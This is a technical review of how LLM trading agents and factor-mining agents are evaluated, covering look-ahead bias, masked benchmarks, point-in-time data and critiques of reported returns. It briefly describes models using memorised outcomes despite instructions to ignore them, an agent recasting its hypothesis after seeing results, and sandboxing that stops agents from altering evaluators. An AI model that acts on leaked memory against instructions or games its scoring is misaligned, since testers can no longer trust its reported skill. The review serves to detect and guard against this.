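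Wang measured this kind of memory by asking models how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022, without giving them any data. The guesses of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff in February 2026, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55), which is compatible with no recall. The drop is about two and a half standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

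Real signals seldom have a correlation above 0.1 with the returns that follow, so even a slight influence from the model's memory of past moves can look like skill. Suppose an agent's scores contain no insight but have a correlation of 0.1 with the moves that the model recalls, which in turn have a correlation of 0.69 with the actual returns. The scores' correlation with the actual returns would be about 0.1 × 0.69, or 0.07, and a tester would mistake them for a good signal.

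Models also differ in how much they remember. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.52 (0.26 to 0.72), Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.24 (−0.09 to 0.54), and the small model Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.06. A ranking of models on 2022 data could therefore partly reflect memory, and a newer model could look like a better investor because its training data cover more of the test period.

### How the future gets into a historical test

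Leaked information enters a historical test most directly when the model recalls specific outcomes, and telling the model to ignore what it knows does not prevent this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced past economic and market figures almost verbatim, despite instructions to respect a historical boundary.

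A model can also know how the market did in a period without remembering any single stock. If it knows that shares fell in 2022, it can hold more cash and lose less than the index. Wang's results show no sign of this in GPT-5.6 Luna, which traded 2022 six times with names and dates visible and six times with both hidden. A model that acted on its knowledge of the bear market would have held less stock when it could see the year, but Luna held more. Its average market exposure was 0.56 with names and dates visible and 0.29 with them hidden, and it lost 9.7% in the first case and 3.7% in the second.

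The people who design a test can also introduce hindsight, for example by choosing stocks of companies that later did well. Xia and colleagues surveyed 80 trading systems and found a reported control for this in 48. An agent's hypotheses can contain hindsight too. If an agent in a 2023 backtest proposes buying chip makers because of demand for AI, the idea may come from articles about the rally that followed. Testing that idea on correctly dated prices can still produce a false discovery.

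Finally, the code can read data from after the simulated decision. For example, a script might scale each price by the average of the whole series, including later prices. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date instead of publication time has a similar effect, measured in a later section.

### Restricting the agent to point-in-time data

In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test that labels every record with the time it became available and withholds it from earlier decisions. The agent can see a company filing once the US regulator has accepted it. Economic series appear as published at the time, without later revisions. The agent sees a five-minute price bar only after it closes, and a news item 30 minutes after publication.

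Filtering on one date column would not keep later information out of a test. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, gives the example of a fund manager whose appointment took effect on December 23 but became public on December 25, so a filter on the effective date would let an agent see it two days early. The benchmark's rules also cover the inputs that an agent uses to filter records. An agent that reads only pre-2020 accounts breaks the rules if it limits them to companies that still exist in 2025, even though every account is old enough. Dropping later records is also not enough if the agent then uses an outdated version of an earlier one.

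Wang's benchmark includes a check of whether the harness follows such rules. The check replays the model's recorded replies on copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen cut day. If this changes anything the agent saw up to the cut, later data must have reached it. To test the check, Wang planted 48 leaks in 12 recorded runs, such as the next day's return or headlines timestamped four hours early. With cuts at fixed points in the period, the check missed 12 of the 48 leaks. The agent decided only every fifth day, and in the 2026 runs no cut fell on a decision day. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

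These controls mainly require labour, because the tester must obtain the publication time and the original version of every record. They cover only data and code, so they cannot remove what the model learned in training or what its developers learned from earlier attempts. Cai and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they revised their prompts using data that overlap the test window.

### Testing only on dates after the training cutoff

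OpenPM addresses the models' memory by testing them on recent dates. Its test ran for 44 trading days, from March 2 to May 1, 2026, after the cutoffs of all five models that built portfolios. The gap between cutoff and test was shortest for Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was around January 2026.

This remedy leaves only a short test window. With daily trading, Opus 4.7 returned 13.7% after spreads, against 5.8% for SPY, and had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 4.32. But over 44 days the standard error of that ratio is about 2.4, so even this result is only 1.8 standard errors above zero, before adjusting for the comparison of five models.

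In a second experiment, one model scored up to 50 stocks and another used the scores to build a portfolio, then held it to the end. Four of the five portfolio builders beat equal holdings of the highest-scoring stocks by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points when GPT-5 supplied the scores, but none did when DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied them. All of these portfolios were chosen on a single day, so a few stocks with strong trends could account for much of the difference. Cai and colleagues call their returns upper bounds and not validated alpha, because the simulation leaves out how the agent's own orders would affect prices.

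Waiting for more data does not fully solve the problem, because new models have later cutoffs. Wang's most recent period ran from January 2 to November 11, 2026, and three of the six models had cutoffs inside it. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a June cutoff, had only about five clean months. The models also share fewer clean dates than any one of them has alone, which weakens comparisons between old and new models.

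*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) concludes that any backtest on historical data suffers from look-ahead, and proposes a real-time benchmark. The benchmark measures how much of the variation in stock returns around earnings announcements a system can explain from information available at the announcement, including its text. The best systems explained close to 20%, compared with 8% for standard benchmarks. Because these returns occur around the announcement itself, the results show how well a system interprets news, but not whether anyone could trade on the interpretation.

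A developer can train a model only on text from before the test period instead of waiting for new prices. Gao and colleagues describe such a model by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in date order. The model has no memory of the test period, so it can be tested over long periods of past data. But training is expensive, and the results apply to the specially trained model rather than the commercial one that people want to use. A model of this size may also be a poor agent. In Wang's blind runs, Llama 3.2 3B made between 1 and 20 decisions per run and usually bought one stock and held it. If such a model finds no signal, it may be too weak to search for one.

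### A statistical test for look-ahead

Gao and colleagues leave the memory in place and test whether it improves the forecasts. They first give Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with a cutoff in December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker and a date. The model must answer whether the share price went up or down that day, or "unknown" if it does not recall. The measure of recall is the probability that the model gives to the two directions together:

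$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Average recall peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, a year of heavy news coverage. For 2024, after the model's training cutoff, recall was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

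The test rests on a simple model of a contaminated forecast,

$$f = \mu(X) + \gamma L\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu(X)$ is the best forecast from the information $X$ in the prompt, $\varepsilon$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from it, and $\gamma$ is the extent to which recalled outcomes enter the forecast. The forecast error is $(1-\gamma L)\varepsilon$ in size. If $\gamma L$ is 0.5, half of the surprise leaks into the forecast, and the expected squared error falls by three quarters without any better reasoning. To detect this, Gao and colleagues regress the outcome $Y$ on the forecast, the recall measure and their product:

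$$Y = \beta_1 f + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 (L \times f) + e$$

A positive $\beta_3$ means that forecasts predict outcomes more strongly where the model recalls more, which points to a $\gamma$ above zero.

In the first application, the model rated 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. In the second application, the model used transcripts of earnings calls to predict how much companies would invest two quarters later. Higher recall strengthened the link between predicted and actual investment by about 12%, with a t-statistic of 2.01, barely above the usual threshold for significance. On data from after the cutoff, recall did not significantly change either relationship.

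The test is easy to run and works with any model that exposes the probabilities of its answers. It shows that memory probably contributes to the apparent skill, but not how much of that skill is false. Part of the result may instead arise because headlines about widely reported events, which have the highest recall, are more informative. The check on data after the cutoff does little to exclude this explanation, because recall there is close to zero for every observation, so the regression has almost no variation to use.

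Memory may also matter in one task and not in another. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same market data with and without company names and asked it to forecast the next 20 days. Including names did not help, and lowered the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the forecasts rank a rising stock higher than a falling one) by 0.047. One possible reason for the difference is that the model recalls a particular event from a headline but not from a table of recent returns.

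### Masked runs and the KTD-Fin benchmark

A masked run hides names, dates and sometimes price levels so that testers can use years before the cutoff. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark built around masking. Its agents trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and receive prices, volumes and indicators derived from them, but no news or company accounts. They start with 1 million yuan, cannot sell short, and pay 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

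The benchmark has four levels of masking. "Bright" runs show real stock codes and dates, "stock-blind" runs hide the codes, "date-blind" runs hide the dates, and "blinded" runs hide both. The harness replaces each code with an alias such as asset_0006 and each date with a day number, in the prompt and in everything the tools return. It computes returns and volatilities from the original prices, so masking preserves any patterns in them. Zhu and colleagues combine the masks with three decision setups, in which the agent receives only a list of stock codes, a fixed table of candidates with indicators, or six research tools that it can use freely.

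The clearest evidence of memory comes from runs in which the model saw only a list of stock codes. Given the real codes, Step-3.5-Flash, the model that Zhu and colleagues studied in most depth, traded and had a median return of −0.16%. Given aliases instead, it kept all its money in cash. In bright runs with market data, it also justified purchases with facts that were not in the data, such as Kweichow Moutai being a "liquor leader", while in blinded runs it cited only returns, volatility and rankings. These explanations are imperfect evidence, because when the codes were hidden and the dates visible, the model still credited one stock with strong "fundamental support", which it had no way of knowing.

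The effect on returns was smaller and varied by model. With research tools, Step-3.5-Flash had a median return of −2.11% in bright runs and −1.83% in blinded ones. Zhu and colleagues repeated this comparison with three other models over ten windows of about 43 trading days, with three seeds each.

| Model | Median return, bright | Median return, blinded | Annual turnover, bright | Annual turnover, blinded |
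|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 | 73.5 |

All three models earned less and traded more when they could not see names and dates. Opus 4.7 changed most, and the share of days on which it placed no orders fell from 20% to 2%. Zhu and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these differences.

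To test the masks, Zhu and colleagues showed ten models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date, and asked each model to identify both. No model named the right stock on its first guess in more than 3.0% of cases. No model found both the stock (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) in more than 1.5%. The masks hid the dates less well, with GLM-5.1 coming within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14.7%, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. A model that identifies the period can use memorised information about the whole market, such as the index's 24% rise between September and November 2024, without identifying any stock. An agent in a long run is also given the index's return since the first day, which could make the period easier to identify.

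### How KTD-Fin splits the returns

The main comparison tested ten blinded models with research tools over 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. Five beat the index's 36.9% return, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85.3%. Fourteen of 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on nine price-based indicators using data up to 2022, also beat the index.

Zhu and colleagues then split each agent's return with a regression across all stocks, which they ran separately for each day:

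$$r_{i,t} = f_{0,t} + \sum_k x_{i,k,t-1}\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The return $r_{i,t}$ of stock $i$ is the sum of a common return $f_{0,t}$, the returns $\lambda_{k,t}$ to nine styles such as momentum and volatility, each multiplied by the stock's exposure $x_{i,k,t-1}$ from earlier data, and a remainder $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. The agent's selection alpha for the day is the average remainder of its stocks, weighted by how much of each it holds. If the common return is 0.5%, the agent's styles earn 0.3% and its stocks return 0.6%, selection alpha is −0.2%. Unlike Wang's regression, which estimates one set of exposures for a whole run, this method calculates them from each day's holdings, so it accounts for changes in the agent's style.

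| Agent | Selection alpha | Style | Common return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.2% | +16.6% | +35.0% | +51.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −0.7% | +29.2% | +41.8% | +70.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −4.7% | +15.5% | +42.5% | +53.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | −7.4% | +26.4% | +29.6% | +48.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | −13.7% | +17.5% | +29.5% | +33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | −14.9% | +11.8% | +40.0% | +36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −38.5% | +23.6% | +38.3% | +23.4% |
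| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −43.0% | +23.1% | +38.5% | +18.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | −61.9% | +27.5% | +39.5% | +5.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −77.8% | +22.0% | +32.1% | −23.7% |

These are averages over seeds, while the leaderboard gives the median seed's compounded return, so the sums differ from the leaderboard's returns.

Nine of the ten agents had negative selection alpha, but Zhu and colleagues give no intervals. If the stock-specific part of a portfolio's return varied by 15% a year, luck alone would give its total over this window a standard deviation of about 22 points. On that assumption, the top six agents' alphas are indistinguishable from zero. The nine negative values are also not independent, since the agents chose from the same stocks in the same years. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the largest losses. The bottom four agents also traded the most, with annual turnover of 73 to 101, against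 at most 44 for the others. Trading costs cannot explain the whole difference, because the formula leaves them out and they would have come to only about 22 points even at the highest turnover.

Under this split, if an agent worked out from prices that recent winners would keep rising, its gain would count as style, not selection alpha. The table therefore gives no evidence that the agents were skilled at picking stocks within a style, but it does not show whether they chose their styles well.

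### Whether masking hides too much

An investor in 2024 could legitimately know that Kweichow Moutai makes liquor and that Yangtze Power is a utility. Masking hides these facts along with the memory of later prices, so a masked test may underrate an agent that would use the facts well. The three models that earned less in KTD-Fin's blinded runs may have done so because they lost such facts, the memory of later prices, or both.

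A model cannot recall outcomes from after its training cutoff, so any benefit from seeing stock names in that period must come from legitimate knowledge. Wang's 2026 test period began after the cutoffs of three models, and names gave them no consistent advantage. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned 2.8% on average with names and 6.3% without, over four runs each. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 8.8% with names and 7.2% without, in one run each. Llama 3.2 3B returned 7.3% with names and −0.6% without, over three runs each, but it made so few decisions that its result depended on a few stocks.

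Across all periods, Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether names were masked. Showing the names raised the return by 1.3 points on average and market exposure by 0.21, and exposure was higher in 38 of the pairs. Significant alphas were no more common in the named runs than in the masked ones, so the agents mostly used the names as a reason to hold more stock.

This answers the objection for Wang's agents, which received a fixed set of indicators and headlines and had no tools. An agent that can research a company may benefit more from knowing which company it is. KTD-Fin's agents had tools, and comparing its bright and blinded runs on dates after each model's cutoff would show how much of the one-point gap between them came from memory.

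## Agents that search price and accounting data for return signals

An agent can look for return signals without placing any trades. It writes a formula that turns past data into a score for each asset, and fixed code tests whether assets with high scores later earned more. Finance papers usually call such a formula a factor, and the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) calls the search for one agentic factor mining. Three studies from 2026 report detailed results. *From Hypotheses to Factors* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) searched cryptocurrency prices, *Beyond Prompting* (Huang and Fan, 2026) searched US share prices and trading volumes, and *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched US company accounts.

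All three agents found formulas that predicted returns in historical data. But most of the formulas resemble known effects, the highest returns depend on low trading costs in small assets, and none of the studies shows that the agent searched better than a simpler program would have.

| | Cryptocurrencies | US prices and volumes | US company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-5.4 | Not named | Claude Opus 4.6 |
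| Formulas tried | 25 signals reported | Not reported | 280 |
| Years kept out of the search | 2024–2025 | 2021–2024 | None |
| Main Sharpe ratio | 1.55 after costs | 3.11 before costs | 0.54 before costs (best signal) |
| Portfolio weights | Equal | Equal | By company size |

### The propose-and-test loop

In each round of a search, the agent reads a log of earlier formulas and their scores, then proposes new formulas, each with a written reason why it should predict returns. Fixed code computes each formula for every asset and date, measures how well it predicted returns, and adds the result to the log, even if the formula failed. The agent cannot change the data, the scoring code or the pass mark.

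The agent writes its formulas in a small special-purpose language with a list of inputs and a list of operations that can be nested. No operation uses future data, so a formula cannot use tomorrow's price by mistake. A person can read every formula, and the code can record every trial, as in Gençay's system.

The restriction also means that whoever picks the inputs limits which effects the agent can discover. If the inputs include company size, for example, a one-step formula is enough to rediscover the old finding that small companies' stocks have tended to earn higher returns than those of large companies.

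### Cryptocurrencies

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 thirteen daily inputs for each cryptocurrency. Six were raw data: the opening, highest, lowest and closing price, the trading volume, and the market capitalization (the total value of the coins in circulation). The other seven were calculated from the raw data: two versions of the daily return, recent volatility, the price relative to its moving average, the gap between the day's high and low, the volume relative to its usual level, and the percentage change in volume.

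The agent can rank or standardize coins against each other on the same day. Within one coin's history, it can take lags, moving averages, rolling standard deviations and changes. It can also apply logarithms, absolute values and caps on extreme values, and add terms together with weights. This is one of the resulting formulas:

$$s_{i,t} = \operatorname{rank}_t\big(-0.6\log(1+\text{size}_{i,t}) + 0.5\,\text{MA}_{10}(\text{range}_{i,t}) - 0.2\,\text{MA}_{3}(\Delta\text{volume}_{i,t})\big)$$

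Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of coin $i$ on day $t$, size is its market capitalization, and $\text{MA}_{10}$ and $\text{MA}_3$ are averages over ten and three days. The score is high for small coins whose prices have swung widely over ten days and whose trading volume has not jumped recently. The hypothesis is that speculators are active in such coins but have not yet crowded into them.

If the code applies the formula as written and measures the range as a fraction of the price, the formula ranks coins almost entirely by size and does little more than pick small ones. The first term differs by 0.6 × ln(100), or about 2.8, between a coin with a market value of $10 million and one at $1 billion, while the second differs by only 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.08, between a coin with a daily range of 5% and one with a range of 20%.

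To pass the gate, a formula needs a high enough information coefficient. For each day, the code computes the correlation across coins between the formula's score and the return from the next day's close to the close after that. The one-day delay gives a trader time to act. The average of these daily correlations must reach one threshold, and its t-statistic must reach another. For example, if the average is 0.02 and the daily values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-statistic over the 1,096 days from 2020 to 2022 is 0.02 divided by 0.2/√1,096, or 3.3. Huang and colleagues fixed both thresholds before each round but do not give their values.

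Only results from 2020–2022 counted toward the gate. The system could record 2023 results for diagnosis, and it kept data from 2024 onward for the final test. After five rounds, the agent picked a smaller set of the formulas that had passed, to avoid near-copies. A ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, then combined them into one score using the 2020–2022 data. The test portfolio bought the fifth of coins with the highest scores and sold short the fifth with the lowest, in equal amounts per coin.

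This portfolio returned 44.55% a year in the final test, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.55, after a cost of 5 basis points on each trade. The returns of the five groups show where the gain came from:

| Coins grouped by score | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −52.9% |
| Second | −52.5% |
| Third | −47.0% |
| Fourth | −35.7% |
| Highest fifth | −10.4% |

The coins the score favoured also lost money, though less than the rest. An investor who could buy coins but not sell them short would have lost about a tenth of their money each year. The strategy therefore depends on short selling, but the cost model covers spreads and price impact and leaves out borrowing fees.

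The headline result is also uncertain because the final test covers just two years, 2024 and 2025. The Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.9. The number of formulas tried earlier does not bias this figure if the signals were chosen without data from those two years. But the study ranks its 25 signals by their Sharpe ratios in the same two years and then describes combining the "top-performing" ones. If the combination used that ranking, the final test was not out-of-sample.

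The effect of higher fees is unclear. In the study's fee table, the annual return is 1.6% at a fee of 0.1%. But if the reported turnover of 0.368 is a daily figure, raising the fee from 0.05% to 0.1% should lower the annual return by about 7 percentage points, to about 38%. The two sets of figures probably come from different portfolios or use different units.

When Huang and colleagues weighted coins by market capitalization instead of equally, the portfolio performed poorly. They conclude that the gains are concentrated in small coins. This fits the agent's convergence on small, thinly traded coins with wide daily ranges and rising prices. It also fits a model published in 2022 by Yukun Liu, Aleh Tsyvinski and Xi Wu, which explains cryptocurrency returns by the market, size and momentum. A regression of the portfolio's returns on those three factors would show how much they leave unexplained,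 but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

GPT-5.4's training data may well include that research, and they probably cover at least part of the test years. Memorization is a smaller risk here than for an agent that trades single assets, because the formula applies the same rule to every coin and cannot select by name the ones that later rose. But the model may still have learned from the data which kinds of coins did well.

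### US share prices and trading volumes

Huang and Fan applied a similar loop to daily data on 8,052 US stocks from 2004 to 2024, excluding shares priced below $5. The agent's ten inputs were the stock's price, previous return, 20-day volatility and estimated bid-ask spread; its price relative to its moving average; its trading volume, volume relative to its recent level and change in volume; and the market's return and volatility. A formula entered the library if the t-statistic of its information coefficient and the Sharpe ratio of its portfolio both passed fixed thresholds on data up to December 2020. They then froze the library and tested it on data from 2021–2024.

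Many of the library's 12 signals are near-copies of one another. Four rank or standardize the same quantity, today's volume relative to the stock's own history, so they put stocks in the same order. Three combine that volume with its latest change, and two share a formula that favours stocks with low volatility and a price below the recent average. That leaves at most six distinct signals, five of which measure unusual trading volume in some way. Huang and Fan mention "thousands of implicit regressions" during the search but do not give the total number of candidate signals.

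A portfolio based on a linear combination of the 12 signals returned 59.53% a year in 2021–2024, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.11. It bought the tenth of stocks with the highest combined scores, sold short the tenth with the lowest, and made money in all 16 quarters. The individual signals had average information coefficients (correlations with later returns) of only 0.005 to 0.027. Such small correlations can still produce a high Sharpe ratio because the combined score ranks about 3,100 stocks every day and the errors on single stocks largely cancel out.

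Trying many formulas and keeping the luckiest one cannot explain this result. The best of 10,000 independent strategies without skill would have an expected Sharpe ratio of only about 1.9 over four years. The more serious doubts are about whether anyone could have earned the return.

The first problem is timing. Each score uses the day's closing price and full volume, but the measured return starts at that same close, before a trader could know the final figures. Huang and Fan report an annualized average daily return of 47.9% for a one-day holding period and 36.3% for a two-day period. If the second figure averages both days, the second day alone earned 2 × 36.3 − 47.9, or about 25%, so a trader who acted one day late would have missed about half the return. For the signal based on one-day volume growth, the same calculation gives 16.3% on the first day and about −0.5% on the second, so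 a one-day delay would have eliminated the gain.

Trading costs matter even more, because the portfolio trades 105% to 114% of its value every day. The 59.53% return is before costs. Huang and Fan report that a cost of 3 basis points per dollar traded cuts the total return for 2023–2024 from 139% to about 75%. The figures in their quarterly table imply a smaller drop, compounding to 122% before costs and 89% after.

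The next table shows returns over the full test period at other cost levels, using the average turnover of 110% a day. The returns are simple averages without compounding, so the return in the first row is lower than 59.53%.

| Cost per dollar traded | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 3.1 |
| 3 basis points | 40% | 2.6 |
| 10 basis points | 20% | 1.3 |
| 17 basis points | 1% | 0.1 |

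If a $10 share has a 4-cent gap between its buying and selling prices, each trade costs half the gap, or 20 basis points, which is more than enough to erase the strategy's profit. Large, heavily traded shares cost far less to trade, but the portfolio puts the same amount into every stock, including small companies with wide gaps. The calculation also leaves out fees for borrowing the shares sold short.

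Huang and Fan's regression cannot show that the agent found anything new. They argue that the signals are more than known effects because the signals' returns remain after controlling for six standard factors: the market, company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. This makes a simple bet on small companies an unlikely explanation, but none of the factors measures unusual trading volume, short-term price reversals or low volatility. The formulas use these three effects, which researchers had studied long before 2021.

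Freezing the library also doesn't remove what the model may have learned about 2021–2024 from its training data. Without a named model or a stated training cutoff, nobody can check how much of the test period falls after that cutoff.

### US company accounts

Liu and colleagues at Google, Boston College, Columbia University and the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business gave Claude Opus 4.6 annual company accounts instead of prices. The formula language has 66 inputs, such as total assets, inventories, research spending and new debt, most taken directly from the accounts. Its 24 operations include ratios, growth rates, moving averages and comparisons with the industry median, which can be nested up to six levels deep.

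The search covered eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment. For each pair, the agent proposed five formulas in each of seven rounds, 280 in all. It saw summary results after each round but never the underlying data. It then had to propose at least one improvement on a failed formula and at least one new mechanism.

To score a formula, the code ran a separate regression for each month from July 1963 to December 2024, relating stocks' returns that month to their ranks on the signal. It left out the smallest companies, and it didn't use a year's accounts until July of the next year, so that investors would already have had them. The signal's t-statistic is the average monthly slope divided by its standard error. A formula succeeded if its t-statistic was above 1.96 in absolute value and had the sign the agent had predicted.

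| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 280 |
| Ran without an error | 270 |
| Significant, with the predicted sign | 159 |
| Still significant beside others from the same pair of themes | 38 |
| Still significant beside the ten most similar published predictors | 9 |

Removing near-copies caused the largest reduction, from 159 signals to 38. In the last stage, Liu and colleagues compared each signal with a public library of 209 predictors from earlier research. They ran a regression on each signal together with the ten predictors whose rankings were most similar to it. Four of the 38 signals were too similar to the published ones for a stable estimate, so the final count is 9 of the remaining 34.

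The first screen was easy to pass. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the same regression to test 113 placebo signals, for which nobody had predicted any effect. The placebos' average absolute t-statistic was 2.83, well above the 1.96 cutoff. Some placebos are variants of real predictors, so they are not pure noise. Even so, their high average makes 159 significant formulas out of 270 weaker evidence than it appears.

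A signal that passes the comparison with published predictors may still earn no more than known strategies. Liu and colleagues regressed the portfolios of the 38 signals on the Fama–French five-factor model, which covers the market, size, value, profitability and investment, and only 8 kept a significant alpha. Two of the 38 passed both this test and the comparison with published predictors. One of them lost its alpha under another standard model, the q-factor model, so only the signal the agent named UltimateAlphaComposite passed all three tests.

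The signal with the strongest result when tested alongside published predictors did poorly on other measures. It is a company's debt, as a share of its assets, multiplied by the growth of its property and equipment, with the sign reversed so that the portfolio bets against companies where the product is high. A company with debt of 50% and growth of 20% scores −0.10, while one with debt of 10% and the same growth scores −0.02. The signal's t-statistic was 5.39 alone and 4.75 alongside the ten most closely related predictors. But its alpha in the five-factor model was slightly negative, and its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.10. Liu and colleagues call the signal new in construction but explained by known investment and debt effects.

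UltimateAlphaComposite has a Sharpe ratio of 0.41. It adds two ranks:

$$s = \operatorname{rank}\!\left(-\frac{\text{debt}}{\text{equity}} \times \text{average asset growth}\right) + \operatorname{rank}\!\left(-\,\text{capex growth} \times \frac{\text{net new debt}}{\text{assets}}\right)$$

Capex is spending on buildings and equipment, and the average covers three years. The agent explained the second term as a bet against companies that borrow and expand at the same time. But the formula also penalizes companies that do the opposite, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. If a company raises capex by 50% and takes on new debt worth 10% of its assets, the product is 0.05. If another company cuts capex by 50% and repays debt worth 10% of its assets, the product is also 0.05, so both get the same low score. The signal may still predict returns, but its record is poor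 evidence for the agent's explanation.

A written reason is also weak protection against overfitting when the agent can revise it after seeing the result. In an early round, the agent predicted that companies with high profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns. The data showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction. The agent then argued that heavy research spending was a better sign of high returns, and combined it with profitability in a signal with a t-statistic of 4.90. A human researcher might reason the same way, but the agent tested the new hypothesis on the same data that had suggested it.

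Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the whole search has this problem, because the agent saw results from all the years in the sample. They correct for 365 tested signals, and 24 of the 38 pass even the strict Bonferroni threshold of 3.81. But correcting for the number of tests does not fully account for a signal that the agent built from earlier successful ones, such as UltimateAlphaComposite. The agent proposed it in the last round by combining the two ideas that had worked best for its pair of themes.

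There is no holdout, so the most recent years are the closest substitute. From 2011 to 2024, 16 of the 38 signals were significant. The average t-statistic fell from 4.64 before 2000 to 3.01 afterwards, but about half of that drop would occur even if the effects were constant, because the later period is shorter. The t-statistics in this subsample analysis also tend to be higher than those in the main results. For example, the signal based on debt and property growth has a full-period t-statistic of 9.94 in this analysis, compared with 5.39 in the main results. The count of 16 may therefore be too high.

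The recent years probably all fall before the model's training cutoff, so they are not new to it either, and its training data included much of the research that produced the 209 published predictors. Liu and colleagues found that only 11 of the agent's 280 proposals directly repeated a published signal, while 198 combined known components in new ways.

### How much money the signals could absorb

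A signal's capacity is the amount of money that can trade on it before the trader's own orders move prices enough to remove the profit. Even a real signal is worth little if its capacity is small. None of the three studies estimates capacity, but their portfolio weights give some indication of it.

An equal-weighted portfolio puts as much money into its smallest stock as into its largest, so the smallest stocks limit how much it can invest. Huang and Fan's data allow a rough estimate of this limit for their strategy. Each side of the portfolio holds about 310 stocks. The median share price is $23 and the median daily volume is 246,000 shares, so a typical stock trades about $5.7 million a day. If the trader wants to stay below 1% of that volume, each position can be at most $57,000, and each side of the portfolio about $18 million. Half of the stocks trade less than the median, which lowers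 the limit, but most of the signals favour stocks with unusually heavy trading, which raises it on the buying side. The strategy might suit a small trading firm, but a large fund could not invest much of its money in it.

The poor result with size weights suggests an even tighter limit on how much can be invested in the cryptocurrency strategy. An investor who wants to invest more has to put most of the money into larger coins, where the signal hardly worked.

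Liu and colleagues' signals should have far more capacity, because their portfolios weight companies by size and leave out the smallest, and the scores change only once a year. But the monthly regressions in the first screen count every remaining company equally, and only 13 of the 38 signals stayed significant when the regressions weighted companies by size. Across the three studies, the signals that could absorb the most money also had the lowest Sharpe ratios, as one would expect if large investors had already competed away most of the returns they could capture.

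### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

*AQuA* (2026) describes a related system with two loops, one for discovering signals and one for developing models. Both loops use stored results from earlier research to inform later proposals. The system blocks the agent's access to the data path and the evaluator, so the agent cannot load later prices or change how the code scores its work.

The three studies aim for the same separation with restricted languages and fixed code. *AQuA* also distinguishes the metrics used to select a candidate from those the researchers report. In Liu and colleagues' study, the t-statistic that guided the search is also the first result they present, so selection inflates it directly. Selection inflates a separate reporting metric less, but still has some effect if that metric measures something similar on the same data. If an agent selects signals by their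 information coefficient, for example, their Sharpe ratios over the same years will also be too high. *AQuA* therefore also evaluates its signals and trading performance on held-out data.

### Comparison with search that uses no language model

Programs searched for trading formulas long before language models existed. Huang and Fan cite work from 1997 that used genetic programming to find rules for trading currencies. Such a program scores a set of random formulas, keeps the best, swaps parts between them, makes small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *VST* (2026), a paper on communication between signal-searching agents, lists two newer methods. One trains a program by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for formulas that work well together. The other is a form of symbolic regression, a search for an equation that fits the data. This form concentrates on the best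 formulas found instead of the average one.

A fair comparison would give each method the same formula language, data, gate and number of trials, and then test the winners on the same later years. None of the three studies does this. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with random or genetic search, and even random search might do well in their case. If a random formula uses three different inputs out of the thirteen, it has a 23% chance of including market capitalization, and half of the formulas that include it would favour small coins. About three of every 25 random formulas would therefore bet on small coins in some form.

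Huang and Fan compare their agent with what they call traditional factor mining on US stocks from 2021 to 2024. They combined each set of signals in two ways, with a linear model and with LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees. These are the annual returns before costs:

| Source of the signals | Linear model | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Traditional mining | 30.9% | 50.8% |

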